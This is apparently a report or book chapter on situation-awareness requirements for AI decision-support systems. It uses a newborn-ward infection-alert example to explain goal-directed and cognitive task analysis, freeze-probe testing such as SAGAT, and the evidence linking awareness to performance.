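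Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, recommend goal-directed task analysis for finding out what an AI system should explain. Since the AI is only part of the situation, it could explain itself perfectly and still leave a nurse badly informed about a baby's condition. Endsley and colleagues had similarly noted that a pilot using an autopilot must still make sure the aircraft holds its course, so automation removes no major information requirement and adds the need to know the state of the autopilot.

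Suppose an alert arrives for a baby whose temperature and heart rate have risen, and the nurse sees that the incubator is too warm. Overheating would explain both signs. But the nurse also has to know that the system receives no data from the incubator, or the nurse might assume the system has already accounted for overheating. The level 3 requirement gives the nurse a way to check the explanation, since if overheating is the cause, the baby's temperature should start to fall soon after the nurse corrects the setting. Judging whether it is safe to wait and see is part of deciding whether to call a doctor.

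Goal-directed task analysis covers only information that changes during the work, and leaves out lasting knowledge such as procedures. This gap matters for an AI adviser because, to judge any alert, the nurse needs to know how often the alerts are false and which illnesses the system cannot detect. These facts belong to the nurse's mental model, so the design team should keep a separate list of them for training. The display then has to show only the facts that matter for the current baby, such as the system's lower reliability for babies this small.

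### The size of a real analysis

A full analysis is much bigger than the ward table. Endsley and colleagues interviewed two airline pilots over many sessions of one to four hours each, then asked ten others whether the draft was missing any goals, decisions or information. Six replied. The overall goal was to get the aircraft to its destination safely, legally, on schedule, efficiently and with satisfied passengers, and the pilots constantly had to trade some of these aims against others. The resulting list is pages long, and Level 1 alone includes fuel temperature, braking force and whether an alternate airport has customs.

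An infantry analysis shows what a single branch looks like. Strater, Endsley and colleagues (2001), in *Measures of Platoon Leader Situation Awareness in Virtual Decision-Making Exercises*, interviewed six officers for about two hours each and took the results through three rounds of review. They arrived at seven main goals for a platoon leader fighting in a town. One of these was to avoid casualties, and a goal beneath it was to avoid detection by the enemy, which had three subgoals:

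- project the enemy's behaviour
- avoid danger areas
- use the available cover and concealment

To project the enemy's behaviour, the platoon leader has to decide which enemy course of action is most likely and which would be most dangerous. That requires knowing, among other things, the terrain, the locations of enemy observation posts, the enemy's strengths and weaknesses, and the likelihood of contact.

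These studies give some support to the idea that goals are more stable than methods. The two airline pilots worked for different companies. One was more likely to follow the airline's flight plan and the other to rely on his own judgement, yet they agreed on which questions to ask about a plan and what information they needed to answer them. *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin, 2021) reports interviews with eight ship's pilots about docking at one wharf on the Saint Lawrence River. The pilots had two methods of docking when coming downstream, but their main goals and information requirements were similar. However, analysts who merge everyone's answers into one chart are likely to find some agreement.

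None of the three studies tested whether a system built from its list of requirements kept operators better informed. Strater and colleagues turned their list into test questions, and the answers to some of them distinguished experienced officers from inexperienced ones. The sample was small, so this is only weak evidence that the list contains the right requirements.

### Different roles and what they need from each other

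The airline analysis does not separate the information needs of each crew member. That is reasonable for two people who sit side by side and share most of their work, but staff on a ward have different jobs. *Using Goal Directed Task Analysis with Army Brigade Officer Teams* (2002) describes an analysis of the goals and requirements of several officers in one brigade, done partly to help design systems for the whole team.

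Sanneman and Shah suggest that a system may have to adapt its explanations to each person's role, including how much detail it gives. Suppose a newborn ward has sent a baby's blood to the laboratory. The nurse needs to know when the result is due. The doctor needs to know which bacteria have grown and which antibiotics work against them. The nurse in charge of the shift needs to know whether the baby will need its own nurse tonight.

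Even a separate analysis for each role can miss what team members need to know about one another. Haffaci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the awareness shared between the ship's officers and the tugboat's crew, although ships longer than the wharf need tugs to dock there. Johnson and colleagues published a method for this problem in 2014, called interdependence analysis. Analysts consider different ways of organising a team of people and machines, and for each one they work out what the members must be able to observe and predict about each other, given how they depend on each other. Sanneman and Shah would add what the members must understand about each other, which would cover level 2 as well.

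If the infection alerts go only to the nurse, the doctor depends on the nurse to pass them on, and the nurse has to be able to predict how soon the doctor will come. If the hospital sends the alerts to both, each may assume that the other is dealing with the baby. The nurse then needs to see whether the doctor has read the alert, and the doctor needs to see whether the nurse has examined the baby. An analysis of either person's goals alone could easily miss these requirements, because they arise from the decision to alert two people.

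The nurse and the AI system depend on each other too. If a busy nurse doesn't enter a temperature for six hours, the system's estimate is based on an old reading. The nurse therefore needs to see that a reading is overdue and be able to predict whether the system will keep producing estimates without it. The system needs a record of when the nurse lifts a baby out of the incubator, because the movement disturbs the signals in ways that could otherwise look like illness.

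### How the analysis goes wrong

Analysts may list the data they have instead of the data the operator needs. A hospital's database might contain a heart rate for every second and nothing about a baby's colour, so a list drawn from it would omit something an experienced nurse looks at immediately. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting how many floors of the buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not be taking off until after lunch. A procedures manual would not include this cue. If no sensor can supply something the operator needs, it should stay on the list, marked as missing, so that nobody assumes the system has taken it into account.

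A related mistake is to copy the current interface. For the decision about where a ship should begin its turn, the docking analysis lists three level 1 items: looking around, the electronic chart display and reports from the officer at the bow. These are all sources of information, so a designer could put the same chart display on a new bridge without learning what the pilot looks for on it, which might be the distance to the corner of the wharf. A simple check is to cross out the name of every device and see whether the requirement still identifies any information the operator needs. Requirements about the AI system itself will fail this check, which is another reason to keep them separate.

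Interviews also tend to miss rare events, because people describe the job as it usually goes. The docking pilots, all highly experienced, described one manoeuvre from memory with the help of a video. On the ward, a list based on ordinary shifts might leave out what the nurse needs when the monitors lose their connection or two babies become ill at once. The analysts can ask what would make each subgoal fail, and can interview experts about difficult incidents they have handled.

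Not every operator needs to see everything on the completed list at all times. In *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, Endsley and William Jones (1997) warn that military networks already produce more data than people can absorb. The command centre in the 1991 Gulf War could handle more than 700,000 phone calls and 152,000 messages a day. Endsley and Jones argue that each unit needs information suited to its own changing needs, delivered in time to use. Pilots likewise do not need to see every item at all times, according to the airline analysis.

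But hiding whatever seems secondary is dangerous. In December 1978, the crew of a DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while they worked on a landing gear problem. The captain did not recognise that fuel was running low, despite indications from his crew, and the aircraft crashed, killing ten people. Any list of what a pilot needs to know would already include fuel, so a better list would not have helped. Endsley and colleagues suggest that a summary can be enough for a subgoal that needs no action, provided it lets the operator confirm that no action is needed yet. While the nurse is busy with one sick baby, a single line could report that the other three are stable and that none of their readings is overdue. The line would have to change noticeably as soon as either stopped being true.

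## Finding requirements in difficult real cases

Goal-directed task analysis depends mostly on what experts can put into words, and experts often know more than they can say. In the late 1980s, Crandall and Calderwood asked nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit how they could tell that a baby was developing an infection, often before blood tests showed a problem. According to Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, the nurses credited experience or intuition and did not explain further.

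Klein compares this kind of knowledge to what a recipe leaves out. A recipe lists ingredients and steps, but an inexperienced cook can't learn from it what the dish looks like when it is ready. A goal analysis might correctly record that the cook needs to know whether the dish is ready but omit how to tell.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out how people think through a task, including what they notice and how they interpret it. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, cites a review that classified more than 100 such methods. She calls the critical decision method the best established. This method uses an interview to reconstruct how an expert handled a difficult real incident. Klein's team used it to study the fire commanders.

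### The interview, pass by pass

The interviewer first helps the expert choose an incident. Klein recommends an unusual event that called for skill, because people handle routine cases without thinking and have little expertise to draw on in completely new ones. The expert also needs to know how the incident turned out. People who never get feedback on their cases may not become experts, and they tend to remember those cases poorly.

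The interviewer then goes through the incident four times, which takes about 45 minutes to an hour. In this invented example, the expert is a nurse on a newborn ward.

The nurse briefly describes how she called a doctor at four in the morning about a baby whose readings were all within limits, and how the laboratory later confirmed an infection.

Together they arrange the events in a timeline. The baby fed poorly at midnight, looked grey at two and was unusually still at half past three. The timeline shows what is still unexplained, such as why the nurse waited two hours after noticing the colour.

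**Deepening.** The interviewer returns to each point and asks what the nurse saw and heard, what she was trying to achieve, what she expected to happen next and what else she could have done. The nurse might explain that she expected the baby's colour to improve after she warmed him, but it didn't. If she says the baby "looked wrong", the interviewer asks where, and compared with what.

The interviewer asks "what if" questions that change the facts, such as whether the nurse would still have called if the baby had fed well, or what a new nurse would have missed. The answers help separate the cues that affected the decision from those that were merely present.

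Hoffman's template for a shorter version of the interview adds questions about guidance, which for a weather forecaster includes the output of computer models. The interviewer asks when the forecaster looked at the guidance, how they knew whether to trust it, and whether it needed modifying. Designers of an AI adviser should ask the same questions about any software the operators already use.

### What the neonatal nurses knew

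Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published the best-known account of the neonatal research in 1993. They interviewed 17 experienced nurses about incidents in which the nurses' own judgement had mattered, and extracted the cues from their accounts. Of the 70 cues, 25 did not appear in the medical and nursing literature. Klein reports that the head of the unit asked Crandall to come back and teach the cues to the staff, including the nurses who had supplied them.

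Militello says that an independent group of nurses judged the findings accurate, useful and specific. Their judgment is good evidence that the interviews captured what nurses believe, but it doesn't show how well each cue predicts infection. Some of the 25 cues may be discoveries and others mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to record the cues both in babies who fall ill and in babies who stay well.

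A model trained only on recorded variables would lack cues that nobody records, such as a baby's colour. It might still outperform the nurses by finding patterns in the heart rate that people cannot see. But a nurse and the model would use partly different evidence, so the nurse could have good reason to disagree with it.

A related study gives some idea of what such a model would miss. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 nurses about necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of premature babies. She divided the incidents they described into 117 stages, each beginning when the nurse's assessment changed. At the third of four levels of concern, nurses mentioned more frequent pauses in breathing or slowing of the heart, both of which monitors can record, in 25 of 43 stages. They also mentioned changes in colour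 and in activity, in 11 stages each, which ordinary monitors don't record directly.

Recorded signals alone contain useful information. In *Clinician observation of physiological trend monitoring to identify late-onset sepsis*, clinicians looked at recordings of babies' vital signs and judged which babies had developed sepsis. The median clinician judged 67% of the recordings correctly. Overall sensitivity was 53%, so clinicians missed nearly half of the sepsis cases. Software may be able to extract more information from the same recordings.

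Hospital records can also reflect a nurse's suspicions, which can make a model seem more useful than it is. For example, a doctor may order a blood test because the nurse is worried. A model that learns that such orders predict infection could look accurate on historical data but alert the nurse only after she has acted. Designers should therefore check how well the model performs using only the data available before anyone suspected an infection.

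One remedy is to record more of what nurses notice. In *The Nurse Perception of Infant Condition (NPIC) Scale*, Nye describes a tool from Nationwide Children's Hospital that nurses use to assess a baby's wellbeing. A model could use these scores, although collecting them would add to the nurses' work and people might score the same baby differently. Militello's later work on sepsis in children found a similar problem with capillary refill, the time colour takes to return to pressed skin. Physicians assessed it in different ways, so one box on a form could mix several measurements.

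### From answers to decision requirements

Analysts turn the interviews into requirements by marking the decisions in each incident, grouping similar ones and focusing on the most important. Klein counts something as a decision if a less experienced person might have chosen differently, even if the expert never considered an alternative. For each important decision, analysts then collect the cues and strategies that experts used.

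The table below does this for necrotising enterocolitis. The difficulties, the cues, and the advice to show changes graphically and highlight unusual values come from Militello's interviews. The errors and the other design ideas are illustrative.

| Decision | Why it is hard | Cues used | Common errors | What a system could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could this baby be developing the disease? | The early signs are common and may only mean that the baby's digestion is immature | Growing girth, feed left in the stomach, hidden blood in the stool | Explaining away each sign separately | Plot the signs together over time and highlight values outside the expected range |
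| Does the baby need a doctor now? | The signs are ambiguous until the disease is advanced | Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection; any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen | Waiting for a late sign | Show when bowel signs and signs of infection first occurred together |

Experts can only describe cues that their present equipment lets them see. Klein reports a study based on 17 interviews with officers of Aegis cruisers like the Vincennes. The analysts found seven cases, from five incidents, in which a crew had tried to work out an aircraft's intent. The combined list of cues from these cases included whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, but not sudden changes in its rate of climb. The officers may have had no use for that information, or the displays may have made it too hard to see. On the Vincennes, altitude was a four-digit number on a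 side display, and by some estimates the crew had to watch it for five to ten seconds to see a trend. Analysts should therefore also ask what experts wish they had known.

A decision-requirements table specifies what the operator needs to see but leaves the designer to work out how to show it. Two projects suggest that this approach can produce better systems. In one, a team that included Klein redesigned the screens that weapons directors use to guide fighters from AWACS radar aircraft. In simulated missions, 12 of 17 directors let at least one enemy strike through with the old screens and 9 of 17 did with the new ones, although they had trained on the new screens for only four and a half hours. In the other, Militello's team built an application that gathers a patient's bowel cancer screening history from scattered records. Ten clinicians answered questions about mock patients more accurately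 with the application, and took an average of 187 seconds instead of 263.

Each team compared its redesign with the existing system. The results are evidence that the redesigns helped, but another team might have produced an equally good design without the interviews.

### Questions for the designer

Interviews cover only the incidents people recall. The list of macrocognitive functions and supporting processes helps designers look for what the interviews missed.

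| Function or process | Question for the designer |
|---|---|
| Making decisions | Can an experienced operator quickly check one promising option, or does the system force a comparison of several? |
| Making sense of a situation | Can the operator find the evidence that does not fit the system's assessment? |
| Planning | Can the operator see what each step depends on? |
| Adapting and replanning | Can the operator change part of a plan without starting again? |
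| Detecting problems | Does the system hide the early signs by which experts detect a problem? |
| Coordinating | Can team members still see what the others are doing? |
| Maintaining common ground | Does everyone who relied on an assessment learn that it has changed? |
| Developing mental models | Do operators find out how cases ended, so that they can learn from them? |
| Mental simulation and story building | Can the operator see the order of events, including the staff's own actions? |
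| Managing uncertainty | Can the operator tell which data are missing, old or contradictory? |
| Managing attention | Will a message draw the operator away from something more urgent? |
| Spotting opportunities | Can the operator take a useful action that the designers did not foresee? |

A system can easily hide early signs by accident. It may smooth out small changes, combine many readings into one score or show nothing until the score passes a threshold. Klein describes an emergency centre where a watchstander most needed to know which organisations had not answered an automated call for help. The software worked as planned, but it listed the organisations it had called on one screen and those that had replied on another, so the watchstander had to switch between them to find the missing names.

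New equipment can also remove information that nobody had recognized as such. In older helicopters, the navigator could follow what the pilot was doing by watching which instruments the pilot looked at and which switches the pilot used. Leon Segal, a former military helicopter pilot, warned that this became much harder when designers replaced the instruments with screens whose buttons change function.

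### Weaknesses and remedies

Memory and hindsight are the most obvious problems with the critical decision method. The nurse in the invented example now knows that the baby had an infection, so the grey colour at two o'clock may seem more significant than it did then. Militello cites research in which people described an incident in the same way three and five months after the first interview. This suggests that accounts stay consistent, but people can also repeat the same mistake. Interviewers can check the timeline against charts and monitor logs. Hutton describes combining interviews with documents, observation and asking people to think aloud as they work.

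Interviewers should also ask about failures. In the bowel disease study, Militello asked each nurse for a case where they had correctly suspected the disease, one where they had suspected it wrongly and one where they had missed the early signs. Interviewers who collect only successes cannot learn which cues also cause false alarms.

Researchers can also give every expert the same simulated case without revealing how it ends. This removes hindsight and makes the answers easier to compare. However, Klein points out that simulations are less likely to uncover new cues, because scenario writers cannot include cues they do not know about.

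The samples are usually small. Seventeen nurses are enough to discover a cue but not to measure how useful it is. Militello found few differences between 14 highly experienced nurses and 5 less experienced ones, but even the less experienced group had at least two years in nursing. In the later sepsis project, 18 physicians worked through simulated cases based on 14 interviews. Militello reports that experienced physicians had 2.6 times the odds of recognising sepsis that novices had, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 13.8, so the result is also compatible with no difference or with novices doing better.

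Analysts may also interpret the same interview differently. In the bowel disease study, two people independently coded a sample of 24 stages. They agreed well about the cues (kappa 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance) but much less about the nurses' actions (0.50). A design team should therefore have at least two people code a sample.

Another obstacle is the work of transcribing and analysing every interview. Militello and her colleagues developed a less laborious set of methods called applied cognitive task analysis. In one, which generally takes 20 minutes or less, an expert divides a job into three to six steps and marks those that require difficult thinking. Another collects short examples of expertise instead of a full incident. After a six-hour workshop, 23 graduate students with no previous experience used the methods to gather accurate and relevant material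 from firefighters and Navy technicians. A small team could begin with these methods and save the full interview for the hardest decisions.

Past incidents also happened without the new system, so they cannot directly show the mistakes it will introduce. Klein suggests interviewing people who use similar systems and writing out, step by step, how an operator would make each important decision with the new one. When analysts tried this for the crew member responsible for defending JSTARS, a radar aircraft that tracks enemy movements, they kept finding that the information needed to judge danger would not be available. Designers can also hold a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the finished system has failed and think of possible reasons.

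None of these exercises fully replaces experience with the real system. Once the system is in trial use, the analysts should interview operators again about cases where they followed bad advice and cases where they rejected good advice.

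## Turning the requirements into tests

A requirement that the nurse knows how fast a baby is getting worse is of little use unless a test can show when a nurse doesn't know. A tester therefore asks a question with a correct answer, such as "How much has this baby's heart rate risen in the past hour?", while the nurse is working on a simulated ward.

Some requirements are hard to turn into test questions. A tester can't score an answer to "Are you aware of the system's limitations?" The designer first has to name a limitation that matters, such as the infection-alert system receiving no data from the incubator. The tester can then ask which of four readings the system does not use. If a team can't write the question, the requirement is probably also too vague to build from.

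The test should score nurses' answers about the baby against the simulator's data, never against the output of the system being tested. Otherwise a nurse who repeated a mistaken alert would get full marks. Some questions should also come when the system is wrong, to reveal whether nurses are just repeating its output.

The team also has to set the pass mark before the test. If a system is meant to improve awareness, Green and colleagues recommend that the requirement state which of Endsley's levels will improve and how. Testers would then compare operators using the new system with operators using the old one.

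### Freezing the simulation

The best-known freeze probe is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley introduced in 1988. It works as follows:

1. The testers write a bank of questions at all three levels, based on the goal-directed task analysis.
2. The operators practise with the system and with a few freezes, so that the procedure itself does not confuse them.
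3. The operators work through a realistic scenario. At a random moment, the testers stop the simulation and blank every display. Operators who could predict the freeze might memorise the screen just before it.
4. The operators answer a random selection of questions on their own, and the testers do not tell them which answers were right.
5. The scenario continues from where it stopped.
6. The testers compare each answer with the simulator's record of that moment, and allow a margin of error that suits the job.

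For a level 3 question, the testers can run a copy of the scenario forward to see what would have happened, or ask experts who have all the data.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used a version of this method with 31 people in a simplified cockpit. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.) They froze a 24-minute simulation twelve times and each time asked 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91. A level 1 question might be whether a certain fuel pump was on. A level 2 question might be whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, which depends on every pump that feeds or drains it. A level 3 question might be whether the tank would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

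Mica Endsley usually advises collecting 30 to 60 answers to each question for every design in the comparison. That is enough to find large differences but not small ones. If operators know the answer 70% of the time, a sample of 30 answers could easily give a score anywhere from 54% to 86%, and a sample of 60 anywhere from 58% to 82%. Those ranges assume that the answers are independent, so they don't apply when ten people each answer six times, which provides less information than 60 people answering once.

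### Scoring an example

In this invented test, twelve nurses each work a simulated shift with four freezes and answer the same six questions at each freeze. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would give a score of about 25%.

| Level | Question | Where the correct answer comes from | Correct out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which baby has the highest temperature? | Simulator record | 46 (96%) |
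| 1 | Which baby has an overdue reading? | Simulator record | 41 (85%) |
| 2 | Which sign is furthest from normal for this baby? | Simulator record and the baby's history | 37 (77%) |
| 2 | Which reading did most to raise the system's estimate? | The system's own calculation | 33 (69%) |
| 3 | What will this baby's temperature do in the next half hour if nobody acts? | A copy of the scenario, run forward | 20 (42%) |
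| 3 | What would the estimate do if the doubtful reading were normal? | The system, run again with a normal reading | 15 (31%) |

The nurses gave 192 correct answers out of 288 (67%), but their scores fell from 91% at level 1 to 73% at level 2 and 36% at level 3. A simple correction for guessing, which subtracts 25 from each percentage and divides by 75, gives 88%, 64% and 15%. The nurses know the readings and mostly understand them, but they have little idea what will happen next.

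Smith and colleagues suggest alerts for low perception scores, combined information for low comprehension scores and predictive displays for low projection scores. These nurses have already seen the readings, so brighter alerts and larger numbers would help them very little. The designer might instead extend each temperature line half an hour ahead and let the nurse see the estimate without the doubtful reading.

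The two level 3 questions may still need different remedies. If experienced nurses can forecast a baby's temperature and new nurses can't, training may help more than a new display. If none of the nurses can predict how the estimate will respond, they lack a mental model of the system, and the designer has to give them a better way to form one.

The opposite pattern, with high scores at level 3 and low scores at level 1, would also be worrying, because it could mean that the nurses repeat the system's forecast without looking at the readings behind it.

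### Questions during the work, and self-ratings

The Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, leaves the displays on. The operator receives a signal that a question is waiting, accepts the question when there is time, and answers while the scenario continues. The testers measure how long a correct answer takes. An operator who already knows the answer replies at once, one who knows where to look takes slightly longer, and one who has lost track of the situation has to search. The delay before accepting the question roughly indicates workload.

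The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks operators to rate themselves, usually after the work. Its ten items cover the demands on their attention (*D*), the attention they have available (*S*) and their understanding (*U*). The usual score is

*SA* = *U* − (*D* − *S*).

This formula is a problem for anyone testing automation. Suppose a nurse's ratings total 12 for understanding, 15 for demand and 16 for supply, which gives a score of 13. A new system then takes over some of the work, and demand falls to 8. The score rises to 20, although the nurse understands no more than before.

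A test of workload is a poor substitute for a test of awareness, and vice versa, although the two are related. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles, but individuals differed a lot.

Self-ratings are useful and easy to collect. Hamilton, Mancuso and colleagues, in *Skilled and Unaware*, treat them as measures of what people think they know, and objective tests as measures of what they actually know. A tester can measure both by asking for a confidence rating after each freeze question. Nurses who answer wrongly may still check the baby if they are unsure, but probably won't if they are certain.

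### How well the measures work

The largest comparison is Endsley's (2021) *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. She counted a measure as sensitive in a study if it detected a difference that the researchers had reason to expect, such as one between two displays.

| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94% in 64 studies that used it as intended; 85.5% across all 152 | 64% |
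| Studies that found harm to performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
| Main concern | Needs a simulation that can stop | Scores partly reflect workload |

The 94% figure for SAGAT is a little high because it leaves out studies that used the method badly, such as by freezing only at the end or combining all the questions into one score. With those studies included, the figure is 85.5%, still well above SPAM's 64%. SPAM also lets operators put off a question until they are less busy, so it can miss the moments when they know least.

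Endsley invented SAGAT, and studies that find no difference are less likely to be published, so the true figures may be lower. Still, *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, also concludes that SAGAT is currently the best general choice, though it reports weak evidence on reliability. In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of SAGAT scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. A nurse who knows a baby's temperature may not know when the next feed is due, so low consistency is less of a problem than it seems, but it is another reason to look at each question separately.

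The evidence for SART is much worse. Green and colleagues cite Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis of subjective and objective measures, which found that SART did not predict scores on factual questions. A few studies showed moderate correlations, but most showed no significant relationship. In one study, people with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers but less accurate. Ratings by trained observers may do better, although the direct comparison with SAGAT came from an infantry study with only 14 participants.

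A supplier who offers SART scores as proof that operators are informed has therefore shown mainly that they feel informed.

### Memory, interruption and looking things up

In Endsley's early experiments, pilots could answer SAGAT questions five or six minutes after a freeze without any apparent loss, and her meta-analysis found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. These findings weaken the objection that SAGAT tests memory because operators answer with the screen blank. Experienced operators seem to remember the information because they are using it. The objection is stronger for isolated numbers, which people can use and immediately forget.

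Critics also say that freezes disrupt the work. The 11 studies that looked for such harm found none, but they mostly measured performance and workload. A freeze can also change operators' awareness, because they learn from the questions what the testers care about. Drawing questions at random from a large bank makes it harder for operators to prepare. A real ward can't be frozen, so the team needs a simulator. For military equipment, Green and colleagues suggest supplementing a realistic field trial with short, more controlled exercises that pause for questions.

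The hardest objection to answer is that operators rightly leave some information in the display rather than memorize it. Airline pilots who mark their landing speeds on the dial would probably fail a freeze question about the exact speeds, and evaluators would mistake the result of good design for ignorance.

Defenders of SAGAT can reply that the questions should cover only what the operator needs to have in mind, and that understanding and projection are harder to look up than single readings. This helps, but somebody has to decide in advance what the operator needs to have in mind, and the requirement should state that decision. For example, "The nurse knows without looking which baby is getting worse" should be tested with a freeze probe, while "The nurse can find the latest oxygen reading within five seconds" should be tested with a timed question while the displays are on.

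### How far awareness predicts performance

Endsley found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance, but that count is weaker evidence than it seems because a study qualified if any measure of awareness predicted any measure of performance. A paper with one statistically significant correlation out of ten counted the same as a paper in which all ten were significant.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, worked out how easy this test is to pass. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of that size has a 41% chance of finding any one of them significant. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is

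1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79,

if the attempts are independent. A nearly perfect record of "predictive" studies is therefore compatible with a modest relationship.

Endsley also averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations and got about 0.46. When Bakdash and colleagues averaged all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers, whether or not they were significant, they got 0.29.

Bakdash (2021) then led a broader meta-analysis of 678 effects from 77 papers. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, which means that differences in awareness account for about 7% of the differences in performance. The plausible range for individual effects was −0.15 to 0.60. In the most recent meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026) combined 87 studies and again found a moderate positive relationship. Their 265 effect sizes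 also cover seven influences on awareness, so only some of those effect sizes concern performance. The kind of task had the strongest association with awareness.

The average might understate the importance of awareness, partly because noisy tests weaken correlations. If the measures of awareness and performance each had a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.43. Additional awareness may also bring diminishing returns. In simulated air combat, F/A-18 pilots did better when their team's picture was more accurate, but the gains shrank as accuracy rose. A linear correlation only partly captures such a pattern.

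Operators using a decision-support system can do well by accepting correct advice, so their awareness matters mainly in the few cases where the advice is wrong, and an average over all cases hides those few.

Better awareness scores still do not guarantee better results. Bakdash concludes that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. The test plan therefore needs to measure both awareness and performance, including how often operators make a correct rejection, meaning they refuse wrong advice.

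### Estimating awareness from the body

If sensors could measure awareness, testers would not have to stop the work. Eye tracking is the most common approach, but it mainly shows where people look. In *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) tested drivers who played a game while an automated car drove. Drivers who received vibration cues about the traffic looked up at the road less often than those without cues but answered more awareness questions correctly, so a measure based on glances alone would have wrongly ranked them as less aware.

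Smith and colleagues tried to predict scores on their freeze probes using six kinds of sensor, which recorded eye movements, electrical activity and blood oxygen in the brain, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. They measured accuracy with *Q*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
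| One model with all the sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Separate predictions for each sensor, then combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Using only eye tracking and the brain's electrical activity gave 0.48 for the total score. All the models beat versions trained on shuffled scores, so the signals contained information about those scores. But Smith and colleagues doubt that the predictions are accurate enough yet to use during operations.

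The results may also overstate how well a model would predict a new operator's scores. Each participant's data appeared in both the training and the test sets, so a model could have learned to recognise individuals who generally scored well. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring trials, so some test scores shared data with training scores.

In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to predict the SART ratings of nuclear control room operators from eleven factors, such as training, teamwork and the quality of the procedures. They report an average error of 13.8%. Their experiment had 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators, who dealt with a simulated leak in a steam generator. Another part of the model used estimates of stress and attention from sensors that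 measured sweating and pupil size. Because SART ratings are operators' own judgments of how informed they are, predicting them accurately does not establish what the operators know.

For now, a design team can use sensors to find moments worth investigating, such as a long period when nobody looked at a baby's chart, but it should not use them to decide whether the system meets a requirement.

### Timing how people detect and reconsider

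Freeze probes show what an operator knows at one moment. Macrocognitive measures record how long the operator takes to reach that knowledge, usually in a scenario that changes partway through. The measures below are illustrative.

| Function | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting problems | The first sign that an expert could notice appears | The operator mentions the sign or examines the baby |
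| Making sense of a situation | Evidence against the first diagnosis appears | The operator states or acts on a different one |
| Adapting and replanning | An assumption behind the plan fails | The operator has changed every step that depended on it |
| Coordinating | One person's assessment changes | Everyone who relied on the old one knows |

Suppose nurses in a test blame a warm incubator for a baby's high temperature and correct the setting, but the temperature keeps rising because the baby has an infection. With the old display, all twelve nurses give up the overheating diagnosis, after an average of 11 minutes. With the new one, eight give it up, after an average of 9 minutes, and four never do. The new display is clearly worse because a third of the nurses never drop the wrong diagnosis, but it looks faster if the testers average only those who did. The testers should report how many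 of all twelve nurses had given up the diagnosis by each point in time.

Scoring speed alone can also reward nurses who abandon any diagnosis at the first contrary reading. The testers therefore need a matching scenario in which overheating is the cause but a faulty sensor suggests otherwise. A good system helps nurses change their minds in the infection case and keep their diagnosis in the faulty-sensor case.

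These measures have far less research behind them than SAGAT. Green and colleagues warn that few behaviour-based measures are established, so a team must either validate its own before the test or risk measuring the wrong thing. Coordination is particularly difficult to measure. According to the National Academies, some researchers have found the idea of common ground hard to apply, with few measures available, whereas objective tests of shared awareness are well developed. A tester can at least ask the nurse and the doctor the same freeze questions separately and see where their answers differ.

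Testers can also use freeze probes to find out why a nurse was slow. They can stop the infection scenario just after the temperature should have started to fall, then ask the nurse what it is doing and what that implies. A nurse who doesn't know it is still rising needs a display that makes the trend easier to notice, while one who knows but still blames the incubator needs help questioning that diagnosis.

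## What the system must track and show while it works

A display can only show what the software behind it has recorded. The infection-alert system on the newborn ward can't warn a nurse that a temperature reading is overdue unless it stores when each reading is due. It can't show that a doctor has seen an alert unless it records who opened the alert. So before anyone designs a screen, the requirements have to list what the software must record.

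### What the software has to hold

The National Academies review describes several kinds of up-to-date information, which it calls models, that an AI system may need in order to work closely with people. The table applies them to the ward.

| Model of | What the infection-alert system would hold | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | Each baby's readings, when staff took them, and what is normal for that baby | An alert for a heart rate that is normal for this baby |
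| The task | Who is looking after each baby, whether a doctor is coming, which tests are pending | Repeated alerts about a baby who is already on antibiotics |
| Itself | Which readings are missing; for which babies its estimates have been poor | Full confidence about a baby much smaller than any in its test data |
| The operator | Which alerts the nurse has opened; whether the nurse is busy with an emergency | A routine message in the middle of a resuscitation |

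The task model matters more than it used to. When people and machines had fixed jobs, an operator could learn once who did what. If tasks can move between the operator and the system during a shift, both need a current record of who is doing each one.

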